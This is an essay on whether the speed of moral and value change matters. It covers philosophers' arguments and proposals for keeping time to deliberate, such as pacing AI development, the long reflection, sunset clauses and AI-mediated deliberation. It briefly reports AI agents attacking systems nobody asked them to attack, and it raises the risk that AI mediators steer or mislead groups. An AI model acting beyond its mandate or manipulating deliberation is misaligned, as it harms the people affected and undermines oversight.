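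Speed still matters even if it is not objectionable in itself. Driving at 100 miles an hour is not inherently wrong, and it may do no harm on an empty track, but speed limits make sense because fast driving usually increases the danger and police can measure speed more easily than carelessness. Hartmut Rosa, the best-known critic of modern acceleration, also concentrates on its effects. Montero and Torres explain in *Acceleration, Alienation, and Resonance* that he connects acceleration with alienation, which he looks for ways to overcome.

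Comparing pairs of cases can fail to show that a factor matters. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that a factor can matter in some circumstances even if it makes no difference in others. For example, if speed doubled the badness of leaving people out, it would seem harmless when nobody was left out, because there would be no badness to double. On this view, speed would matter morally in its own right, but only alongside other wrongs. In practice this differs little from the instrumental view, since ending the exclusion would solve the problem in either case.

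### Parfit on gradual change

Some philosophers have given reasons to care about pace that do not depend on mistakes or unfairness. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting beliefs. A person at two times is connected to the degree that direct links hold between them. Connectedness is strong if the person has at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as nearly everyone has. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man of 80 may have few direct links with himself at ten, but the chain between them is unbroken.

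To extend this to societies, imagine that each society has 100 norms and replaces 90 of them at a steady pace, the slow one over 200 years and the fast one over ten:

| | Slow society | Fast society |
|---|---|---|
| Norms replaced per year | 0.45 | 9 |
| Norms left after 10 years | 95 or 96 | 10 |
| Norms left after 60 years | 73 | 10 |
| Norms left after 200 years | 10 | 10 |

Even the fast society replaces only about one norm every 40 days, so by a daily standard like Parfit's, both societies change gradually. Both also keep the same ten norms in the end. They differ in how much changes within one person's adult life. Someone who turns 20 as the slow change begins will still live by nearly three-quarters of the old norms at 80. In the fast society, only a tenth of the old norms are left by the time the same person is 30.

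Extending Parfit's ideas to societies needs care because societies are not persons. Parfit was asking what gives someone a reason to care about their own future. A society cannot dread pain or look forward to old age, although its members can. So the mere fact that a country has little in common with itself two centuries earlier harms nobody. Parfit's ideas apply better to the individuals in the fast society, who may find it hard to recognise themselves in their old diaries.

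Weak links with one's past are not always a loss, because people often want to outgrow their old values. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) asks how anyone can do this deliberately. As she sets out the puzzle, a person whose new values follow from their old ones is only working out who they already were. But if the new values don't follow from the old ones, the change is not the person's own doing: "I change, but I do not change myself." Callard answers that the old self can instead depend on the new values, because people can act for the sake of values they do not yet fully hold. For example, a student may listen to difficult music because she suspects it is worth loving.

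Learning to care about something new takes practice. If a change in values happens too fast, people may end up with new opinions about what is good without having learned to care about it. But how fast is too fast depends on the person, because some people learn more quickly than others.

### Cohen and Scheffler on attachment

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that valuable things deserve some protection simply because they exist. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes this as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could replace it. He was a socialist and did not extend the bias to injustice. In a review, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the rule as an inequality. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and *Δ* the strength of the bias, people should replace the old thing only if:

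*y − x > Δ*

If an old library is worth 10 and the bias is 2, the town should keep it when the new design is worth 11 and replace it when the new design is worth 13.

The rule helps people decide whether to replace something, but both imaginary societies replace the same norms and differ only in timing. Bader says it is unclear what Cohen would think about that difference. Cohen's bias covers everything that will exist whatever people do, including things that do not exist yet. If a replacement is bound to come, cherishing the old thing might mean delaying the replacement, or respecting the new thing might mean not caring when it comes.

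Over the 200 years, a replaced norm lasts an average of 100 years in the slow society and five in the fast one. Its replacement is in force for the remaining time, which averages 100 years in the slow society and 195 in the fast one. Judging which society did better requires a reason beyond Cohen's bias to prefer years of the old norms to years of the new ones.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers such a reason that starts with the people who value things. Quigley (2024) explains in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that, for Scheffler, valuing something includes being disposed to preserve it and vulnerable to distress at its loss. Someone who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without feeling much when it closes. Quigley adds that attachment grows with familiarity. After a loss, people usually grieve and go through a transition before they are open to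 a replacement.

Pace matters here because attachments take time to form and fade. If a custom declines as the people attached to it die, hardly anyone has to give up something they love, whereas in the fast society almost every adult has to. But slow change can also hurt. If the slow society replaces one custom every 20 years and everyone has to drop it at once, a person who lives 80 years loses about four familiar customs. In the fast society, people lose the original custom and then nine others that hardly anyone had time to love. The loss therefore depends on whether customs end before people's attachment to them does, which a slow pace only sometimes prevents.

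Scheffler also writes in *Equality and Tradition* (2010) that people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as looking after something that began before them and will continue after them. They cannot see a norm that lasts one year this way. The fast society could still give people this sense by keeping its songs, festivals and funerals while it gave up obedience to parents.

Attachment also needs some justification, because people can become attached to bad things, and a sceptic could call attachment itself a bias to overcome. Quigley answers that people who always look for improvements and never accept what they have are likely to be miserable. Someone who kept comparing their husband with other men would be an example, although loyalty can also keep people in bad marriages. Quigley's answer is a good reason to resist constant replacement, but a weaker reason to resist a single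 rapid change after which things settle down.

### Parents and children

People may also want to share enough norms with their parents and children to praise, blame and advise one another without explaining everything. Whether speed threatens this depends on whose norms change. If people keep the norms they learned by the age of 20, a grandmother in the slow society could disagree with a grandchild 60 years younger on as many as 27 of the 100 norms. In the fast society, a brother and sister ten years apart could disagree on 90.

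But families grow apart when their members change at different rates. If everyone in the fast society changes together, the members of each family will still share the same norms at the end of the decade. They might even agree more than families in the slow society, where each generation is a little behind the next.

In the fast society, a mother who keeps up with her teenage son still can't advise him from experience about the newest norm, because they have both lived by it for the same few months. Rosa calls this the "contraction of the present", where the present is the period in which past experience is still a reliable guide to what will happen. As the present contracts, parents have less to teach that will still hold when their children are grown.

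A fast change also affects how people remember the dead. A man whose father died just before the change began may know within ten years that his father would have thought him a bad son. In the slow society, most people who would judge each other that harshly would never have met. But a campaigner of 60 in the fast society may live to see her cause succeed, which is impossible for anyone who starts a 200-year change.

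### Hanson's clock

Hanson thinks that the calendar is the wrong measure. He concedes that faster change could make the drift of values worse for people who discount the future at an intermediate rate, meaning that they care somewhat less about each later year. The table gives the weight that people in year 0 would attach to the final values if these arrived after ten years or after 200:

| Yearly discount | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 200 years |
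|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 82% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0% |

Someone who doesn't discount the future cares equally about the result in both societies, and someone who discounts it by half every year hardly cares about the result in either. But someone who discounts by 2 percent a year will give the result about 46 times as much weight in the fast society as in the slow one, so any dislike of the new values will feel much more urgent there.

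Hanson replies that concern for others should scale with actual rates of change instead of an "arbitrary" outside clock. Each year in the fast society contains as much change as 20 years in the slow one. If people apply the 2 percent discount 20 times a year in the fast society, the final values get a weight of 2 percent in both societies, and there is no extra reason for alarm. For the same reason, Hanson says in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that people should let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without digital minds, even if the change happens sooner.

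The argument works if discounting reflects how unfamiliar the future has become. But people also care more about the near future because of who will be in it. A woman with a five-year-old daughter cares what the world will be like in ten years because her daughter will be 15 then, however many times the economy has doubled. The calendar isn't arbitrary for people, because their pregnancies, childhoods and friendships follow it.

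### Speeding up everything

The simplest way to test how much calendar time matters is to speed up everything else in the fast society to match. The table shows three versions of this test, one per row. The last column assumes a life of 80 years at the normal rate.

| What runs 20 times faster | Time to argue, compared with the slow society | Calendar years until results appear | Steps within one lifetime |
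|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | a twentieth | 20 | all ten |
| Values and thought | the same | 20 | all ten |
| Values, thought, growth and ageing | the same | 1 | four |

In the last row, children grow up in one calendar year and people die of old age after four. They see the results of each step by the time the next one begins, as people in the slow society do. The two societies now differ only in relation to the outside world, such as in how many winters a person lives through. Nobody in the fast society could reasonably complain that values were changing too quickly, so speed in calendar time has no moral importance of its own.

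Pace matters relative to deliberation, but also relative to how soon results appear and, if attachment and family life count for something, relative to the length of a human life. In the middle row, people have all the time they need to argue, but they have taken all ten steps before they see the results of the first. Ten years might feel to them like 200, and a daughter's childhood like 400.

Faster thinking might not even give people more time to argue. As Rosa, in *What is Social Acceleration?*, explains, time becomes scarce only when the amount to be done grows more than the speed of doing it:

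*change in time needed = growth in the amount to do ÷ growth in speed*

If the distance people travel triples while their speed doubles, they spend one and a half times as long on the road. Likewise, if AI raised ten times as many moral questions and helped people settle each one five times as fast, they would need twice as much time as before. Rosa cites a 1975 American study in which people with dishwashers spent slightly more time at home than people without them. The researchers who interpreted it thought that households had used the time they could have saved to do more things or do them better.

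### People and institutions that stay slow

Biological humans will probably not speed up as much as digital minds. If digital minds debated moral questions 20 times as fast as humans do, someone who took a two-week holiday would miss the equivalent of 40 weeks of argument. People could accept the conclusions on trust or ignore them, but could hardly take part in the debate. Even if the digital minds had no complaint about their own pace, humans could still object that they had no say in norms that governed them.

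In *What are the effects of the acceleration of social rhythms?* (Rosa and Lussault, 2014), Rosa says he thinks the world is already "too fast for autonomy", because people can no longer plan their lives and democracies only react to events. He sees two possible futures, one in which people re-engineer their minds and bodies to keep up, and another in which they regain control through changes that include a basic income and an economy beyond capitalism. He prefers the second, but by the end of the exchange he fears the first is more likely.

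Some people would fall behind sooner than others. Rosa (2011), in *Aceleración social*, points out that the sick, the poor and the unemployed often have to live more slowly than others, while groups such as the Amish choose to. He adds that democratic debate is very hard to speed up, and that it needs more time as society changes faster, because people agree on less, know less about future conditions, and make decisions with longer-lasting effects. Yet new technology leaves them less time for each decision. A parliament might spend years on a law about cloning, by which time researchers have moved on to other methods. Decisions then tend to pass to courts, markets and private individuals.

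The political theorist William Scheuerman describes a similar shift within governments. According to the publisher's summary of his *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, executives are designed to act quickly, whereas legislatures and courts are designed to think things over. Power therefore moves towards presidents and ministers when events move faster. The problem is even harder for constitutions, because they are meant to last indefinitely. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, Scheuerman worries that rapid change favours ways of adapting a constitution that involve too little public participation.

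These arguments support the instrumental view. The harm comes from exclusion and from the advantage faster institutions gain over slower ones, and it would disappear if all institutions kept the same pace. The evidence is also thin. In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, van Kersbergen accepts that the theory of social acceleration is rich but says that it lacks causal and empirical precision. Not all official slowness is worth protecting, either. The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes the slowness of democratic deliberation from the slowness of institutions that fail to deliberate at all. The Lords' delay over the slave trade was a failure to deliberate. Swiss voters seem to have valued slow deliberation in 2000, when they rejected a proposal to shorten democratic procedures to pass laws sooner.

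### Legitimate change at any speed

The researcher Nora Ammann proposes to judge whether a change of values is legitimate by how it came about. In one of her examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He listens to it attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same new value, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa.

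Ammann suggests two differences between the two cases. Daniel directed the change himself, and he could have slowed, stopped or reversed it at any point. In another of her examples, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps serving videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to change, and the system's owners wanted attention more than they wanted to broaden anyone's taste. Ammann thinks this change is only partly legitimate.

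None of this makes any particular speed objectionable in itself. Daniel's change was acceptable although it took only weeks, and a cult's conversion of a new member could be objectionable even if it took years. But speed affects whether people can stop a change they dislike. If they need a year to realise that they dislike a new norm, they can still stop a change that takes ten years, but not one that is complete within a month.

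The standard would also rule out some good changes. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody could choose the change for themselves or correct its course. A critic might add that some worthwhile changes are dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann thinks losing some good changes is worth accepting, because people who give up on legitimacy risk much worse.

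Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed would tell us little about either society. Elsa would say yes too, and Carlsmith notes that almost anyone is glad that the process that formed them did not produce someone with other values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad. People in the fast society, though, can at least remember holding the old values.

Very slow change can fail the same standard. If a third society took 2,000 years to replace the 90 norms, a person who lived for 80 years would see three or four of them go, and might not notice. Nobody would have chosen the overall change or been able to stop it. The biologist Daniel Pauly described something similar among fisheries scientists in 1995. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so no generation saw the full decline. The same can happen within one life.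 Someone who moves to a very rich city may at first be angry at the poverty there, and stop minding after a few years without having thought of a reason to.

People could at least have noticed a faster change and argued about it. But slowness isn't wrong in itself either. If historians kept good records and citizens reviewed them every 20 years, people could notice a 2,000-year change and decide whether to continue it.

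### How much weight attachment can bear

Parfit's argument that pace matters in itself gives little reason to prefer the slow society, and Cohen's has no definite implications for timing. The arguments from attachment and family life are stronger because they do not depend on anyone's being mistaken, excluded or powerless, so they still apply when the two societies are equal in those respects. However, they concern pace relative to human lives, so they would not apply to digital minds that formed and lost attachments much faster. A determined instrumentalist could also count a lost attachment as one more harm of adjustment, and it makes little practical difference who is right.

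The better a new custom is, the less delay attachment to the old one can justify. If waiting 20 years would spare people all the pain of losing the old custom, the wait would be worthwhile only if that pain were worse than 20 years under the old custom instead of the new one. A town might well wait to change how it buries its dead if the old and new ways were almost equally good, because its older residents would lose a great deal from a quick change and nobody would gain much. No attachment comes close to justifying 20 more years of slavery, or of laws that keep people in violent marriages.

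Attachment is also not a reason to delay change forever. People become attached to a new custom as they grow used to it, and the reasons for going back to the old one weaken. The woman of 60 may always miss the obedience she expected from her daughter, but her granddaughter will not miss it.

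## Proposals to keep time for deliberation

People who want more time to examine a change in values can slow AI development, postpone the choices that are hardest to undo, or deliberate faster. These approaches differ in how much time they gain, who decides and what they cost:

| Approach | Time gained | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI | Days to more than a decade | AI companies, governments, or the United States and China together | Later benefits, and a smaller lead over less careful rivals |
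| Postponing irreversible choices | A few years to a million years | Whoever can enforce the delay | Less growth, and a risk that today's powerful stay in power |
| Deliberating faster with AI | Weeks or months of debate | Whoever runs the AI, and the people it consults | A risk that the AI steers the outcome |

### Slowing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use the time to make the models safer. He adds that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate.

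*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two steps that Amodei announced on November 30. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that makes future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would make all frontier companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

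The pause has a real commercial cost for the company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

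The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, because every new model would have to wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Together, the two analyses give these median delays:

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
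|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly worse. Even if all research stopped, the gain would be modest. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level, in which case six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days. He compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

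These delays are much shorter than the time past moral changes have taken. Families in Dingxian took about 20 years to give up foot-binding, and a majority of Americans came to favour same-sex marriage 15 years after Gallup first asked about it. The longest delay in the table is five months, or about 2 percent of 20 years. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a day shorter than the public notice that the US Food and Drug Administration must give before an advisory meeting. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

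The comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who delayed training mainly to improve security and alignment. Engineers can make progress on both in six weeks. Lifland thinks the 14-day experiment is also useful practice for longer waits.

Other proposals would add years for deliberation. Lifland thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which is also Ege Erdil's median date for full automation.

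Someone would have to enforce such a long delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Neither government trusts the other, so much of the plan concerns verification. A domestic rule would be simpler. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a legislature set a waiting period of 10 days, which might rise to 90. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each model with an auditor, who could allow early use in an emergency.

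Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would postpone great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. People whom AI might have cured could also die because of the delay. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) adds that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long slump in funding that might be hard to end. A slump would give people plenty of time to deliberate, but they would not have chosen its length. The objection has little force against a two-week wait.

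### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a much longer delay, but only for irreversible choices. In a "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then work out what is valuable before doing anything permanent, such as settling other star systems. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in which this period lasts "perhaps tens of thousands of years". *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects other estimates, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "a million years".

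Even the shorter versions of the long reflection would leave time for slow feedback. If each trial of a form of upbringing took 25 years, 500 years would allow 20 rounds. But people would have to spend those years trying different ways of life as well as thinking about them. MacAskill accepts this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he doubts that a true long reflection will ever happen and recommends approximating it with a world that keeps its options open and encourages cultural and political experiments.

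More recent proposals put less weight on a single long pause. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because people might make today's errors permanent. He now recommends "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans need a long process of correcting their own flaws, such as being bad at philosophy without realising it, before they are ready to build powerful AI.

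AI might also do the reflecting. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, consider a system that completes the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. If its conclusions differed greatly from what people believed, someone would have to either impose them on people or let the system argue for them like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib prefer the second option but doubt that the system would persuade many people. If it did, people would still need time to examine its arguments for themselves.

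Goldstein and Salib also object that a long reflection would have to stop ordinary economic growth, because growth would otherwise transform how people live before the reflection was finished. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. If growth may continue, they do not see what the proposal adds, since free societies have already been debating their values for centuries.

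It is also unclear how the reflection could begin. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* mentions the objection that making humanity safe would already require large and irreversible decisions about matters such as global government. These are among the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform.

Ending the reflection could be just as difficult. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson warns that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If 95 percent of the population had to agree to end the reflection, just over 5 percent could prolong it indefinitely. The people with the most to lose from change would have a strong reason to do so, as the planters and their allies did when Parliament debated the slave trade.

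Defenders can answer that a ban on irreversible choices need not protect existing injustices. It would allow a parliament to free enslaved people, for example, because the law could in principle be repealed later. But somebody would have to decide which choices count as irreversible, and powerful people could apply that label to any reform they disliked. This is a good reason to postpone only a few specific acts. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

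### The charge of value totalitarianism

Hanson made a harsher accusation in his 2012 comment on “Intelligence Explosion”, although he was not discussing the long reflection. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow progress towards advanced AI until researchers knew how to give such systems stable and desirable values. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism, in which a central power controls social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change. He defined "value totalitarians" as those who would control everything related to values to prevent unwanted value change, and would sacrifice growth until they were sure of that control.

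He doubted the plan was feasible. Either every team building AI would have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others, which would give it enormous power. He also noted that people teach their children values but are horrified by brainwashing that leaves children unable to question what they have learned. Even so, he thought value totalitarianism should be considered as a possible response to conflict between generations.

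The forum post that reprints the comment argues in response that anyone who builds an AI system makes choices that shape its values, so if giving it friendly values is brainwashing, giving it unfriendly ones is too. This answers the complaint about brainwashing but not the worry about power, because it still matters whether one group chooses the values of every system or many groups make different choices.

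The charge fits some proposals better than others. A worldwide authority that spent centuries deciding which values could spread would come close to Hanson's definition. A 60-day wait would not, since it restricts how companies use their models and leaves everyone free to argue for any values. An international limit on computing power falls in between. It would not regulate opinions, but the inspectors who enforced it would need intrusive powers that a later government could misuse.

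### Sunset clauses and trial periods

Sunset clauses already give legislators a modest way to keep a choice open. A law with a sunset clause expires on a fixed date unless they renew it. Its supporters therefore have to win a second vote to keep it, whereas people who regret an ordinary law have to organise a majority to repeal it.

Britain used a temporary law for a serious moral question. In 1965 Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder for five years. Hanging would then have returned unless both Houses voted to make abolition permanent, which they did in December 1969. Members who were unsure could support a trial, and by the second vote they had four years of experience to consider.

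A sunset clause makes legislators vote again if they want to keep a law, but it can't ensure that they think carefully about it. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, it set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

The length of the trial also has to suit the norm. Five years may be enough to see whether murders rise sharply, but a five-year trial of a new way of raising children would end while the oldest were in kindergarten. A legislature could renew such a law every five years and still know little about its main effects until the fourth renewal, after 20 years. It could use the earlier votes to check for harms that appear quickly.

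Some trials also create people or organisations with an interest in continuing them. Suppose a country let AI systems own property for ten years. By the end, the systems might hold a large share of the country's wealth, employ people and pay for political campaigns. If they also had feelings, taking their property away could be a serious wrong. Keeping a trial reversible would therefore require limits on its size as well as its length, such as a cap on how much each system could own.

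### Deliberating faster with AI

People could also keep up with faster change by reaching decisions sooner. The best-known experiment is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in 2024. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal people could reach agreement by reasoning together. It worked as follows:

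1. The members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those likely to win the most support.
3. The members criticised the winning statement.
4. The AI used their criticisms to write revised statements, and the members chose among them.

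The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. The successful statements respected the majority's position but included points from dissenters. The main findings held up in an online citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

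A 56 percent preference is only slightly more than half, and the human mediators were not professionals. The AI's main advantage is that it can work with thousands of groups at once.

Public bodies have tried related tools on a larger scale. In March 2024, Taiwan's government invited randomly chosen citizens to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, and about 450 took part in small video groups with an automated moderator. Parliament passed a law against such fraud that July. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county spent about a month proposing ideas for the area's future and voting on one another's. They cast more than a million votes, and AI sorted the ideas into themes. More than 80 percent of voters agreed on over half of the ideas. The participants were volunteers, so their views may not represent those of all residents. Neither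 exercise dealt with a deep moral disagreement.

Some people may not want AI to help with deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that they were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. If people who distrust AI stay away, deliberation sped up by AI will leave out some of those most likely to object to the changes AI is causing.

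AI-assisted deliberation would help most where people privately agree but do not know it, as many Chinese parents may have done over foot-binding. A mediator who collected their opinions in confidence and reported that most of the district felt the same might have brought the public pledge forward by years. Such deliberation would have done less about slavery, because enslaved people had no seat in Parliament, and a statement that satisfied every member of the Commons in 1792 could still have been terrible.

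A mediator cannot shorten feedback delay, the time it takes to see a decision's results. If a town needs two years to debate a new form of schooling and 20 to see how the pupils turn out, reducing the debate to a month cuts the total from 22 years to just over 20.

The mediator may also influence what people agree on, because it chooses which points to include and how to word them. The Habermas Machine did not check facts, and its developers trained it to write statements that people would endorse, which may reward vagueness. AI can change minds in conversation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short talks with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, with effects that lasted a couple of months. A system with other instructions could use the same ability to spread errors.

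Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing the system's instructions, which has weakened chatbots' influence in experiments. They can also give the same opinions to systems from several developers. Very different statements would show the group that the choice of mediator mattered. The systems could share a bias even if their statements were similar, so some groups should deliberate without AI for comparison.

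### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the suggestion to concentrate on making AI safe and leave other difficult questions until safe superintelligence can advise people. They accept this for problems that will arise late. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for technology that directly reshapes human preferences, although they want a few people to study it. They also suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. This would keep the main benefit of the long reflection while giving up little, since nobody yet depends on other stars.

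Other problems will arise before AI can advise us on them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. AI might also disrupt how people reason before it is good enough to help govern that disruption.

Some chances to act will also disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rivals may find it easiest to share power while neither knows who will win. If the United States and China each preferred a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, both could gain by promising now to share. Once one had won, it would have little reason to make that promise.

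Institutions and people also need time to prepare. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians who know nothing about AI may be unable to learn fast enough during a crisis. The same reasoning applies to norms whose effects take years to show. People can postpone deciding whether to adopt a new form of upbringing everywhere, but if they want 20 years of evidence first, some families have to volunteer to try it 20 years before the decision. Waiting for better advisers before starting a small trial would only delay the results.

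People also have to decide early what kind of AI advisers they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an AI adviser could confirm its users' existing views or encourage them to question them, and that it could help a politician pursue selfish aims or refuse to. Politicians already choose many of their human advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and may want the same from AI. If companies provide it, the advice may be of little use for the decisions people postponed to wait for it.
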